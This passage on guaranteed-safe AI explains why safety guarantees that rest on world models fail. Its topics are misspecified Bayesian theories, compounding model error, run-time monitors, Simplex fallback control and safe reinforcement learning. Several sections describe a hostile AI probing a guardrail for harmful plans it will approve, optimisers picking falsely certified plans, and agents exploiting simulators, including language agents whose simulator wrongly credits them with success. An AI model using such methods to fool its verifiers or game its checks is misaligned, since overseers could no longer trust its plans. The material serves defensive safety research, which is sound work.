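Like the earlier paper, this one requires that one of the candidate theories be correct. The bound C × R does not depend on that requirement, but without it more data need not bring the posterior closer to the real world. Bengio and colleagues defend the requirement by allowing theories of any length in natural language, mathematics and computer code, which covers every known scientific model. Such generality demands a lot of computation, and Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that any family of theories that includes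 an exact description of physical law would be intractably large. A real network can represent only some of the theories in such a family, and the true one may not be among them.

### When the true theory is missing

Suppose the AI at the waterworks proposes reversing the flow in the old main, which nobody has tried, and the harm to avoid is unsafe tap water. One theory assumes the pipe's joints are sound and gives harm a probability of 0.001. The other assumes the joints leak and let in dirty water from the soil, and gives 0.01. Neither theory includes the sediment lining the pipe, which a reversed flow would stir up, and the true probability of harm is 0.3.

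If the theory of sound joints has weight p, the average probability of harm is 0.001p + 0.01(1 − p), which never exceeds 0.01. A guardrail that uses the more pessimistic theory gets 0.01. With a limit of 0.02, both guardrails approve an action whose actual risk is 15 times the limit. Years of ordinary records would not reveal the mistake, because the sediment stays in place while the water flows in its usual direction. Adding a third theory called "something else" would not help by itself. Somebody would have to specify the probability of harm under that theory, and the theory would also have to predict the ordinary records so that Bayes' rule could update its weight.

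Even data about the action itself would not correct the estimate. Suppose engineers isolate the main, reverse the flow 20 times and get unsafe water 6 times. Each bad result multiplies the odds in favour of leaky joints by 10, and each good one multiplies them by 0.991. If the two theories start with equal weight, the odds end at about 880,000 to 1. Almost all the posterior probability is then on a theory that puts the risk at 1 per cent, although harm occurred in 30 per cent of the trials. An engineer would conclude that both theories are wrong, but Bayes' rule only compares theories with each other.

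Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved a general result of this kind for independent data. Under certain conditions on the prior and the size of the set, the posterior concentrates around the theory with the smallest *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the truth. This is the average, over observations drawn from the true distribution, of

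log(true probability / probability under the theory).

For reversed flow, it is 0.78 under the theory that the joints leak and 1.46 under the theory that they are sound, so the leaky-joints theory is the least bad.

Statisticians call a set of theories *misspecified* if the true theory is not in it. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) explains that the posterior's uncertainty ranges are then unreliable and that collecting more data generally does not solve the problem. A common repair is to take the probability each theory gives the data and raise it to a power below 1, which makes the posterior less confident. With a power of 0.1, the odds after the 20 trials would be about 4 to 1 instead of 880,000 to 1. These odds are more reasonable, but the average harm probability still cannot exceed 0.01.

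The posterior does not always settle, either. In an example like one that Bengio and colleagues give in the oracle paper, a coin is fair, but the only theories are that it lands heads 60 per cent or 40 per cent of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60 per cent theory by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. When heads are 20 ahead, the odds favour that theory by more than 3,000 to 1, and when tails are 20 ahead, they favour the other theory by the same amount. If the tosses continue forever, both leads occur infinitely often, so the posterior keeps swinging between near-certainty in one false theory and near-certainty in the other.

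Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a more realistic failure in simulations. Half of their data points lay exactly on a flat line and the rest were scattered around it, but every theory assumed the same scatter everywhere. The flat line was one of the theories and predicted best. Yet as the data grew, the posterior favoured ever more complicated theories that predicted badly. Raising the likelihood to a suitable power below 1 largely fixed this, because the set contained a good theory.

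### Predictors that are part of the world

Engineers can add the sediment to the theories once somebody thinks of it. It is harder to write a correct theory of a world that contains the predictor, because the predictor's forecasts can change the events they predict. Suppose customers rush to withdraw their money from a bank if the predictor publishes a risk of failure above 0.5. The bank then fails with probability 0.95, and otherwise it fails with probability 0.01. Forecasts of 0.95 and 0.01 are therefore both accurate, and the choice between them largely decides whether the bank fails.

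Sometimes no published forecast can be accurate, because people act on it. Suppose the risk of a flood is 0.8 unless the operator of a dam opens the spillway, which cuts the risk to 0.1. If the operator opens it whenever the published risk is above 0.5, then any forecast above 0.5 makes the risk 0.1, and any other forecast leaves it at 0.8.

The design for a disinterested predictor treats publishing a forecast as an action with its own effects. The predictor estimates what the risk would be after publishing each possible number, and a forecast is self-consistent if that estimate matches the number published. Separate software chooses among the self-consistent forecasts by rules that people can audit, such as preferring the safest. If no forecast is self-consistent, the software can choose the one that comes closest. This works for the bank and dam examples as long as the theories describe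 the customers and the operator correctly.

That condition is especially hard to meet when other systems model the predictor. Suppose a hostile AI system studies the guardrail to find harmful plans that it will approve. A correct theory has to include this system, whose behaviour depends on its model of the guardrail and therefore on the guardrail's calculations. If each has to simulate the other's entire calculation before finishing its own, neither finishes. The guardrail can avoid this loop by using a simplified description of the hostile system, but the description may be wrong in exactly the cases the hostile system is looking for. Bengio and colleagues state their guarantee for a single predictor and leave interactions among several predictors to future work.

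Other agents also change their behaviour over time. Appel and Kosoy give the example of traders who study an AI's past investments to make money at its expense. The disinterested-predictor paper requires every future event to follow a causal mechanism already at work in the past. This requirement is reasonable for the laws of physics, but a trading strategy invented next year to exploit the predictor may have no precedent in its data.

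### Sets of probabilities

*Imprecise probability* lets a theory give a set of probabilities instead of a single number, as in the earlier storm forecast. A theory of the old main could put the probability that reversing the flow causes harm between 0 and 0.4. The theory is true even though it doesn't mention sediment, because the actual probability, 0.3, is in that range. A guardrail that assumes the worst case uses 0.4 and rejects the action.

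Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author writing as Diffractor introduced *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of learning built on such sets, in 2020. Appel and Kosoy later proved how well an agent can learn with them. In each of T rounds, the agent chooses an action, makes an observation and receives a reward between 0 and 1. For each action, a theory gives a set of probability distributions over observations. The environment may use any distribution in the set and may change it from round to round in response to what the agent has done. A theory is true if the environment always uses distributions from the theory's sets.

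Each theory has a value V, the highest average reward an action can guarantee even if the environment always makes the worst choice the theory allows. The agent's *regret* over T rounds is T × V minus its expected total reward. The researchers prove upper limits on regret that hold whichever theory in the collection is true. For two families of problems, the limit grows roughly in proportion to √T. If the limit is 10√T, the average shortfall per round is at most 0.1 after 10,000 rounds and 0.01 after a million.

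Because the limit holds for every true theory, engineers can include both broad and narrow ones. A household robot might have a narrow theory that predicts people's movements precisely and a broad one that allows people to do almost anything. The robot learns to benefit from the narrow theory if it is true, and still has the broad theory's guarantee if it is not. The agent also does not have to simulate its opponents. They may know its entire algorithm, except for its next random choice, as long as the results stay within the sets.

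The guarantee still requires at least one theory to be true. If the range for the reversed flow ended at 0.05 instead of 0.4, it would again exclude the true value. A range from 0 to 1 is certain to include that value, but using it for every untried action would make the guarantee vacuous. The reward must also be a known function of the action and the observation, which leaves the problem of specifying harm unsolved. The algorithms behind these limits are also not computationally efficient.

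A limit on regret is also weaker than a limit on the chance of harm. With a regret of up to 1,000 over 10,000 rounds, an agent could get no reward in hundreds of rounds without contradicting the theorem. That may be acceptable for a robot that breaks cups while it learns to wash up, but not for an agent running a waterworks, which could make a town ill hundreds of times while it learns which way the water should flow.

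## What a wrong world model does to the guarantee

A safety proof that relies on a world model limits the risk of harm only if the model is right. If it may be wrong, engineers can estimate the real risk from how often the model errs at each step, or from how likely the whole argument is to be mistaken. Both estimates can be far off when an AI searches through many plans, because the search may settle on a plan for which the model is wrong.

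### Errors that add up

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how errors in the world model weaken the guarantee. Suppose a proof shows that a plan satisfies the specification for n steps according to the model, and the model is wrong at each step with probability at most ε. The plan then satisfies the specification in the real world for all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

Until the first error, the real system does only what the model allows, so the proof still covers it. The first step is error-free with probability at least 1 − ε, and so is each later step if no error has happened before it. The chance of n steps without an error is therefore at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The errors need not be independent, but ε must limit the chance of an error at each step given that none has happened yet. If engineers know only that the overall chance of an error at each step is at most ε,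 they can add up the chances instead, which gives a probability of at most nε for any error in n steps.

With ε = 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, (1 − ε)ⁿ and 1 − nε both give a chance of success of at least about 0.90. With ε = 0.000001 and a million steps, (1 − ε)ⁿ is about 0.37, while 1 − nε is zero and guarantees nothing. A controller that makes 20 decisions a second takes a million steps in about 14 hours. To keep the chance of success at 99 per cent for that long, ε would have to be about one in 100 million. These are worst cases, since an error in the model does not always lead to harm.

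The same bounds apply to a stochastic model that gives harm a small probability r. Suppose that at each step the true probability of any event differs from the model's by at most ε. The model and the real system can then be run side by side so that they move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − ε each time. The chance that they have separated after n steps is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is never more than nε, so the real risk is at most r + nε. If r is one in a billion and ε is one in a million, the real risk over 1,000 steps could be as high as about one in a thousand. Such results are called simulation lemmas. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) proves the tightest version for expected rewards and shows that the older, linear bound is its first-order approximation.

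A learned simulator is usually slightly wrong at every step, and each prediction becomes the input for the next. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) measured how these errors grow in a network that predicts the motion of a four-legged robot. After Singh removed 30 per cent of the network's weights, the network kept 90 per cent of its predictive skill one step ahead but only 39 per cent at two seconds (100 steps), so a test of single steps would have missed most of the damage.

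The value of ε must also hold in the states that the plan reaches. Suppose one road section in 10,000 has a defect that the model leaves out, and engineers correctly measure ε = 0.0001 on sections chosen at random. A vehicle that crosses 1,000 random sections has about a 90 per cent chance of avoiding every defect. But if its daily route includes a defective section, it encounters the defect on the first day.

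Singh's robot experiment shows that a simulator's average accuracy can be a poor guide to whether control policies trained in it will work. The recorded data contained 200 seconds of trotting on flat ground, during which the robot never fell. Singh then fine-tuned 18 copies of the published simulator on new data. All 18 predicted the test physics more accurately than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, but control policies trained in 13 of them failed. The tests used one robot in a physics program that Singh had built, so the proportion of failures may differ elsewhere.

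### Doubt about the whole argument

Some errors are present from the first step, like the sediment that neither theory of the old water main included. If the model has a 1 per cent chance of containing such a flaw, that chance does not grow with every step. It belongs in a separate calculation, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) set out in *Probing the Improbable*:

P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | unsound) × P(unsound).

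A safety argument is sound only if all of it is correct, including its assumptions about the world. Suppose a proof puts the risk of harm at one in a billion, but its world model has a 1 per cent chance of being inadequate, and harm has a 10 per cent chance of following if it is. The possibility of an inadequate model then adds a risk of 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, which brings the total to about one in a thousand, a million times the proved figure. A better proof that reduced the proved risk to one in a trillion would leave the total practically unchanged, whereas halving the chance of an inadequate model would halve it.

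Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. A proof checker almost eliminates mistakes in the calculations, which is valuable because they are common. About 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. But a checker doesn't catch mistakes in the model. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, physicists at Los Alamos expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The yield was 15 megatons because their model neglected reactions involving lithium-7, even though the theory they relied on was sound and they knew the stakes were high.

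One of their examples is a safety argument for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States. Physicists had calculated that the chance of its producing a form of matter that could destroy the Earth was below two in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake in each would give a 0.3 per cent chance of at least one. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the argument. The physicists had used the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody could have observed the Earth's destruction. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected estimate was lower than the original, so the physicists' reassuring conclusion was apparently true despite the flaw in their argument.

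This example supports the objection that doubt about an argument could lower the estimated risk as easily as raise it. Ord and colleagues reply that a figure of one in a billion leaves almost no room below it, so almost any plausible risk under a flawed argument raises the total. They are right, but the size of the increase depends on P(harm | unsound), which they call the hardest part to estimate. If that probability were one in a million instead of 10 per cent in the first example, the total would be about one in 90 million.

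They also address the worry that no risk could ever be shown to be small, because any argument might be flawed. A second, independent argument reduces the doubt. In the waterworks, a lock on the drain might prevent 99 per cent of the harm that an inadequate model would otherwise allow. The total risk would then fall from one in a thousand to one in 100,000, as long as the model's flaw did not also affect the lock.

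### "Possibly perfect" systems

Safety engineers faced the same problem with nuclear reactors. The British plant Sizewell B has two systems that can shut it down. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody expected it to be free of faults. It was allowed to fail in up to one of every thousand emergencies. The other is hard-wired and so simple that it might contain no design faults. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) calls such a system "possibly perfect" and shows how to assess the two systems together.

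Let p be the probability that the complex system fails in a given emergency, and q the probability that the simple one is imperfect, meaning that it would fail in at least one possible emergency. The reactor is in danger only if both systems fail at once. Littlewood and Rushby cautiously assume that an imperfect simple system fails whenever the complex one does. The probability of joint failure is then at most p × q. Multiplying is valid because imperfection is a fixed fact about the simple system's design and does not make the complex system any likelier to fail in a given emergency. Engineers cannot multiply the failure probabilities of two complex systems in this way, because both tend to fail in the same difficult emergencies. Even if each fails only once in a thousand emergencies, engineers cannot claim that both fail together only once in a million.

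A mistake in the safety requirements can affect both systems, so the full bound is approximately C + p × q, where C covers such common causes. With C = 10⁻⁵, p = 10⁻³ and q = 10⁻², the bound is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Cutting q, the simple system's probability of imperfection, a hundredfold to 10⁻⁴ would only lower the bound to about 10⁻⁵, because C would remain. A valid proof of the simple system does not make q zero, since the specification used in the proof may be wrong.

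Random testing can provide a value for p, and Littlewood and Rushby consider it feasible down to about one failure in 10,000 emergencies. They suggest values for q between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴, based on proofs, tests and scrutiny of the design, but acknowledge that nobody had experience in estimating such probabilities. A later paper, *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system*, proposes using the operating record of similar systems. About 300 comparable systems without a flaw would support a q of 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, by the formula for failure-free trials.

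No such record exists for world models of power grids or societies. The closest evidence is discouraging, because all three of the verified server systems described earlier had bugs outside the proved protocols. Proofs have improved since then. But until builders of world models have a comparable record, a figure such as "1 per cent inadequate" is a judgement and should come with a range.

Guaranteed safe AI resembles the reactor, with a complex AI as the main system and a simple verifier as the possibly perfect one. But if the AI looks for plans that the verifier will accept, an imperfect verifier makes harmful proposals more likely, so it is no longer valid to multiply the AI's chance of proposing a harmful plan by the verifier's chance of being imperfect.

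### Searching for the best certified plan

Suppose the verifier has certified all 1,000 of the waterworks' pumping plans for tomorrow as safe. One of them would burst the old main, but the verifier certified it because the model omits a half-closed valve there. An operator who chooses a plan at random has a 0.1 per cent chance of picking the dangerous one.

The AI instead picks the plan with the largest predicted saving on electricity. Because the model omits the valve, pumping through the old main looks cheap as well as safe. If the other plans save up to £100 and this one appears to save £150, the AI always picks it. The model is as accurate as before, and only the way the AI chooses a plan has changed.

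The danger from an error in the world model depends on how much it raises a dangerous plan's score. Suppose a search picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans, one of which is dangerous. If the error doesn't change that plan's score, the search picks it 0.1 per cent of the time, as a random choice would. If the plans' scores follow a bell curve and the error adds two standard deviations to the dangerous plan's score, the search picks it about 12 per cent of the time. With four standard deviations, the figure is about 76 per cent. Errors that raise the score may well be common, because leaving an obstacle out of a model often makes a plan look both safer and easier to carry out.

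A more accurate world model helps less when an AI searches for high-scoring plans than when a plan is chosen at random. Suppose better accuracy cuts the share of plans with false safety certificates from one in a thousand to one in a million. A randomly chosen plan is then a thousand times less likely to have a false certificate. But an AI that searches a million plans, one of which has a false certificate, will still choose that plan if its score is high enough.

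*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves a general result about such errors for systems with finitely many states and actions. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The model is *exploitable* if it ranks one policy above another that is actually better. The theorem covers any set of policies that contains all small variations of at least one policy. Unless all the policies in the set are equally good in the model or in reality, the model either ranks every pair correctly or is exploitable. This still holds if only near-optimal policies are available. The theorem does not show how large the ranking errors are or whether a search will find them, so evidence on that has to come from experiments.

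### Agents that exploited their simulators

In the best-known early example, from *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a version of the video game Doom. The agent practised entirely inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the game from 10,000 recordings of random play. Its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100. A temperature setting controlled how random the network's predictions were.

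| Temperature | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the two lowest temperatures the agent almost always survived to the end in the simulator, but in the real game it did slightly worse than random play, which scored 210. At a temperature of 0.1 the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. In earlier runs the agent had learned to move in a way that made fireballs vanish as they formed. A verifier that used the same simulator could have correctly proved that no fireball would ever hit the agent.

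The problem persists in recent, far more capable systems. *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (2026) examines agents that practise tasks in a simulated environment, where a model predicts the results of their actions and judges whether they succeeded. The researchers checked these judgements by replaying the recorded actions in real program code. The simulator wrongly reported success in 37 of 1,024 attempts after 30 rounds of training, and in 131 after 75 rounds. Wrong reports of failure stayed between 8 and 12 throughout. Only the errors that earned the agents a reward increased, as one would expect if training selected for them. A general loss of accuracy should have increased both kinds of error.

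A similar pattern appears in *LOGIGEN* (2026), where agents learned to help users played by a language model. Agents trained with a highly predictable user earned higher rewards in training, but their performance suffered when other models played the user. Agents trained with a more varied user held up better, much as the Doom agent did at a higher temperature.

Training in an imperfect model can still produce good results. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained robot arms in a video model that sometimes showed a grasp succeeding when the real one would fail. They started many simulated attempts close to the critical moment, so errors had less time to build up, and updated the model with new recordings of the improved robot. On three real tasks with one type of arm, the average success rate rose from 51 to 80 per cent. An earlier method without these precautions reached 64.5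 per cent. With another type of arm, the new method raised the rate from 15.5 to only 28.9 per cent.

These experiments show that ordinary training can find a model's errors without anyone intending it to. None of the agents had to satisfy a formal verifier, though, so the experiments don't measure how often a search would find falsely certified plans.

### Conservative models, bounded goals and short horizons

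A conservative model is the most complete answer to the problem of search. If the model allows everything the real system can do, no certificate is false, so even the most thorough search has nothing to exploit. Errors also cannot accumulate, because ε is zero. But the doubt about the argument remains, because someone still has to establish that the model allows everything the real system can do. If it leaves out the half-closed valve, the AI can exploit that omission, however cautious the rest of the model is.

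Designers often make learned models more cautious where predictions are uncertain, for example by lowering the predicted reward. This prevents a search from exploiting the model's errors only if the uncertainty estimates reflect how large those errors may be. The simulator Singh studied estimated its uncertainty from the disagreement among five predictors. The estimates were good at identifying which predictions were worse, but only 4.6 per cent of the true outcomes fell within one standard deviation of the predictions, when about 68 per cent should have. Any safety margin based on those estimates would be far too narrow.

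Another approach corrects the model where a search is likely to go. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) treats training as a game in which one player improves the simulator and the other looks for the policy whose predicted value is furthest from its real one. This addresses the selection problem directly, but it requires finding out what the policy does in reality. Jiang and colleagues could let a robot arm drop a banana to learn this, but a waterworks can't let its main burst to improve a model.

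Dalrymple and colleagues also want specifications that an AI can satisfy completely, "in order to relieve optimisation pressure". If a higher score is always better, an AI has a reason to keep searching. If the goal is to save at least £60, 500 of the 1,000 plans appear to meet it, including the dangerous one. A random choice among those 500 picks the dangerous plan 0.2 per cent of the time. If the target is £140, only the dangerous plan qualifies, so the AI would choose it. Bounded goals reduce the danger from search when many safe plans meet them, but they don't prevent errors from accumulating or correct a flaw in the argument.

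They also conflict with Ammann's proposal to block hidden messages by requiring a provably unique answer, such as the cheapest timetable. To find that answer, the AI has to search for the lowest predicted cost, and an error like the missing valve would show up there. Engineers may have to choose between leaving the AI able to send hidden messages and giving it a reason to exploit errors in the model.

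Short horizons help mainly by limiting how much the risk of error accumulates. With ε at one in a million, a 1,000-step plan has a 99.9 per cent chance of meeting no error. But if such plans run back to back for a million steps, the chance of meeting no error is still 37 per cent. Shorter plans improve that overall chance only if something changes between them, for example if engineers measure the state again or correct the model.

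Planning only a short way ahead can also give a search less opportunity to exploit errors in its model. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a controller that does this and replans at every step. When it had to swing up a jointed pendulum, its predicted and actual rewards differed little over 30 test episodes, so it was probably not exploiting its model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calculates how far ahead a planner can safely look. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and two policies count as dangerously misranked if one is better by more than 1 in the model but the other is better by more than 1 in reality. If the model's probabilities are off by at most 0.01 in every state, no such pair exists up to an effective horizon of 11 steps. With an error of at most 0.0001, the limit is 101 steps. Making the model a hundred times more accurate therefore extends the horizon only about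 tenfold, because a longer plan has more steps that can go wrong and more reward to lose after each mistake.

A plan can pass a check that looks only a short way ahead even when a crash is already unavoidable. The verifier must therefore also require the plan to end in a safe set, and it can determine which states belong to that set only from the model. If the brakes are weaker than in the model, a vehicle approaching a wall can pass every short check until it is too close to stop.

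## Detecting a wrong model during operation

Engineers who aren't sure that a model is right can keep checking it while the system runs. A *run-time monitor* is a program that compares the sensor readings with what the model allows. If a reading doesn't fit, the monitor hands control to a *fallback controller*, which is usually simpler and more cautious. This can prevent harm only if the monitor detects the mismatch early enough and the fallback controller works in conditions that the model doesn't describe.

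### Deriving the monitor from the proof

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) showed how to derive a monitor from the verified model. Its example is a water tank that must never overflow. At least once every ε seconds, a controller measures the water level x and sets the flow f, which is positive when water enters and negative when it leaves. The tank holds at most m litres and can drain at up to 1 litre per second. A proof shows that the tank never overflows if the controller always chooses a flow with −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε.

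A monitor that checked only whether the level is below m would be useless, because the tank has already overflowed when the check fails. The ModelPlex monitor instead takes two consecutive readings and checks whether the model could have produced the second from the first. If the level was x and is now x⁺, after a flow of f⁺ for t⁺ seconds, the monitor requires

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε, x ≥ 0 and x⁺ ≥ 0.

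To find these conditions, a theorem prover tries to prove that the model can get from the first reading to the second. It can't do so for arbitrary readings, so the monitor checks the conditions it can't prove in advance during operation. Every step of the proof follows the rules of the logic, so the monitor cannot leave out a condition.

Suppose m is 10, ε is 1 and the tank holds 9.5 litres. The controller may then choose a flow of up to 0.5. If it chooses 0.4 and the level a second later is 9.95 instead of 9.9, the monitor raises an alarm even though the tank has not overflowed. Real sensors and valves are never exact, so a practical model has to allow some tolerance.

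ModelPlex produces two kinds of monitor besides the *model monitor* just described. A *controller monitor* checks each action before it reaches the valves and replaces a forbidden one with a default action proved safe. A *prediction monitor* checks whether the next state could become unsafe if the real system departs from the model by a limited amount.

Under the theorem about the model monitor, the current state is safe if the model has been proved safe, the system started in a state the proof covers, and the monitor has accepted every pair of consecutive readings so far. The model allows each observed step, so it allows the whole run, and the safety proof covers every run the model allows. This improves on an ordinary proof because the model has to be right only about this run, not about every possible run. But the theorem covers the run only up to the latest reading. The theorem about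 the controller monitor extends to the next state. If an action passes that monitor and the physics in the model holds for one more step, the system stays inside the set used in the safety proof, so the next state is also safe.

Suppose the inlet valve sticks and lets in 0.3 litres a second more than the controller requests. When the 10-litre tank holds 9.5 litres, the controller monitor allows a flow of 0.5 litres a second, and a second later the tank has overflowed by 0.3 litres. The model monitor reports the fault only after the overflow. A prediction monitor built for an error of up to 0.3 would have rejected any flow above 0.2, but engineers must know the maximum error in advance. If the excess flow could exceed 1 litre a second, the drain could not keep up and no fallback would stop a full tank from overflowing.

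Mitsch and Platzer state that their fallback is provably safe only if the real system's deviation from the model has a known limit. Without one, the monitor still detects deviations when it takes a reading, but the response is only "best-effort". The theorem also assumes that the readings give the true state. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose sensors reveal only part of the state.

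### The Simplex architecture

The *Simplex architecture* is an older way to combine an untrusted controller with a trusted one. An advanced controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the system. A decision module switches to a baseline controller if the advanced one could soon cause a safety violation. In the original design, engineers must prove that the baseline controller and the decision module keep the system safe according to a dynamics model. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) notes that ModelPlex also checks whether the system complies with the whole model, including the physics, whereas Simplex monitors check the safety of the control decisions.

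Proving the baseline controller safe is hard when the equations of motion are nonlinear. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for this proof, so both controllers can be black boxes. At each step, the advanced controller proposes one command, and the baseline controller extends it into a complete plan, such as "carry out this command, then brake until the vehicle stops". The decision module checks the plan against the model. If the plan passes, the module stores it and carries out its first command. If the plan fails or the check takes too long, the module continues with the last plan it stored.

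In the example of the vehicle approaching a wall, the speed is 20 metres per second, the modelled braking is 8 metres per second squared, and decisions come every half second. At 40 metres the advanced controller proposes coasting. After half a second the vehicle would be 30 metres away and need 25 to stop, so the module accepts the plan "coast for half a second, then brake". At 30 metres the controller proposes coasting again. This would leave only 20 metres, so the module rejects the new plan and starts the stored braking plan. The vehicle stops 5 metres from the wall.

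The safety theorem requires the system to start with a stored plan that is *permanently safe*. If the system carries out such a plan and then repeats its last command forever, it stays within its limits under every disturbance the model allows. The decision module must also accept only permanently safe plans. The system is then always safe, whatever the two controllers do, because a safe plan can only be replaced by another safe plan. Under a second theorem, which concerns usefulness, the advanced controller is never overruled if each of its commands leaves a way to recover and the other two parts find and accept a safe plan whenever one exists.

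Mehmood and colleagues tested the architecture on 15 simulated F-16 aircraft crossing a circle. When neural networks alone steered them, two collided. With the architecture in place, all 15 stayed at least 1,500 feet apart and flew in a pattern something like a roundabout.

However, the decision module can check a plan only against its model. If the vehicle's brakes deliver only 4 metres per second squared, the plan stored 30 metres from the wall was never safe, and the vehicle hits the wall at 12.6 metres per second. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs an accurate model and reply that traditional control theory does too.

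### When the warning comes too late

A model monitor would detect the weak brakes, but possibly too late to prevent a crash. The vehicle in the earlier example, travelling at 20 metres per second, starts braking 25 metres from the wall because the proof assumes a braking strength of 8. The model predicts that after half a second the vehicle will be travelling at 16 metres per second, 16 metres from the wall. If the true strength is 4, its speed is 20 − 0.5 × 4 = 18 metres per second, and it has travelled 9.5 metres, so it is 15.5 metres from the wall. The monitor correctly reports a violation, but stopping from 18 metres per second takes 18²/(2 × 4) = 40.5 metres, so the vehicle still hits the wall.

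A faster monitor would not have helped. The vehicle needed 50 metres to stop but had only 25 when it began to brake, so even an instant alarm would have come too late. Before then the vehicle had not used its brakes, so no reading could have shown that the model was wrong.

The fallback works only if the vehicle is in a safe set under the true dynamics when the fallback takes over. Suppose a separate emergency brake adds 8 metres per second squared of deceleration. With worn pads on the main brakes, total deceleration is 12 metres per second squared, so the vehicle needs 324/24 = 13.5 metres and stops 2 metres from the wall. But if the main brakes are weak because the tyres can't grip a wet road, the emergency brake adds nothing. Both causes can trigger the same alarm, but the fallback can handle only the worn pads.

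Testing the brakes earlier would also help. If the vehicle brakes for half a second 60 metres from the wall, the monitor measures the true braking strength with 50.5 metres left and 40.5 needed to stop. This assumes the road near the wall is like the road used for the test. A prediction monitor built for any strength between 4 and 8 would not need this test, but it would have to start braking at 50 metres, as in the more cautious proof.

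### Learning while the model is wrong

*Reinforcement learning* trains a controller by trial and error, rewarding it for good results. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer combined it with ModelPlex. While the readings pass the model monitor, the learner may choose only actions that the controller monitor permits. After a violation, it may try any action, because the safety theorem applies only while the model is accurate and no longer gives a reason to prefer some actions to others.

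The method was tested on a simulated car following another, with 12,848 starting situations. To make the model wrong, the simulation moved the cars 2 units closer together without warning, with a probability of 5 per cent. After three different amounts of training, the controllers learned with this method crashed from 3, 7 and 5 of the starting situations, while those produced by ordinary learning crashed from more than 10,000 each time. However, the safer controllers fell too far behind the other car from over 12,000 of the starting situations.

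When the disturbance had a 50 per cent probability, crashes rose to 41. They fell to 34 in a version that rewarded the learner for returning to situations the model describes. These results are encouraging, but they come from one simple simulator with small disturbances, and no theorem covers what the learner does after an alarm.

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) replaces the single model with a set of candidates. The learner takes only actions that are safe under every candidate and drops a candidate when an observation contradicts it. It can also choose safe actions that help tell the candidates apart. For example, if a vehicle's candidate braking strengths are 4, 6 and 8 and a brief brake test measures 6, the learner can drop the other two and start braking later.

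In a cruise-control problem with an unknown error in the acceleration, the new method had no safety violations in 1,000 training episodes, while the earlier method had 204 crashes. The theorem behind the new method requires one of the initial candidates to be accurate, much as the Bayesian guarantees require the true theory to be in the set. It also assumes that there is always an action that is safe under all the remaining candidates.

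If the true braking strength is 2, the brake test contradicts all three candidates. The published algorithm then permits every action, because no candidate remains under which an action could be unsafe. A practical version would need a separate rule for this case, and the theorem does not specify one.

### Safety filters on learned world models

Robots that work from camera images often have no equations to check. A neural network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, the *latent state*, and predicts how an action will change it. A *latent safety filter* uses these predictions to estimate whether the robot can still avoid failure after a proposed action, and substitutes a safer action if not. But the network may predict nonsense in unfamiliar situations. In one example, a simulated car drove into a forbidden area that was missing from the training data, and the network predicted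 that the car would jump to a safe place.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents UNISafe, a filter that treats unfamiliar situations as failures. Several networks learn to predict the next latent state from the same data. Their predictions tend to be similar where data are plentiful and to differ elsewhere. If their predictions for an action differ by more than a threshold, the filter counts the result as unsafe. It learns to steer away from such situations several steps ahead, without waiting for a reading that contradicts the model.

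In the main simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The team ran each version from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Older latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, counting all uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

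The last version also treats ordinary randomness as a sign of danger, which makes it slightly safer but much less useful. UNISafe halved the failure rate, though one attempt in five still failed. In replays of 50 recorded sequences in which a real robot arm had knocked over a Jenga tower, the tower fell less often with UNISafe than with the older filter.

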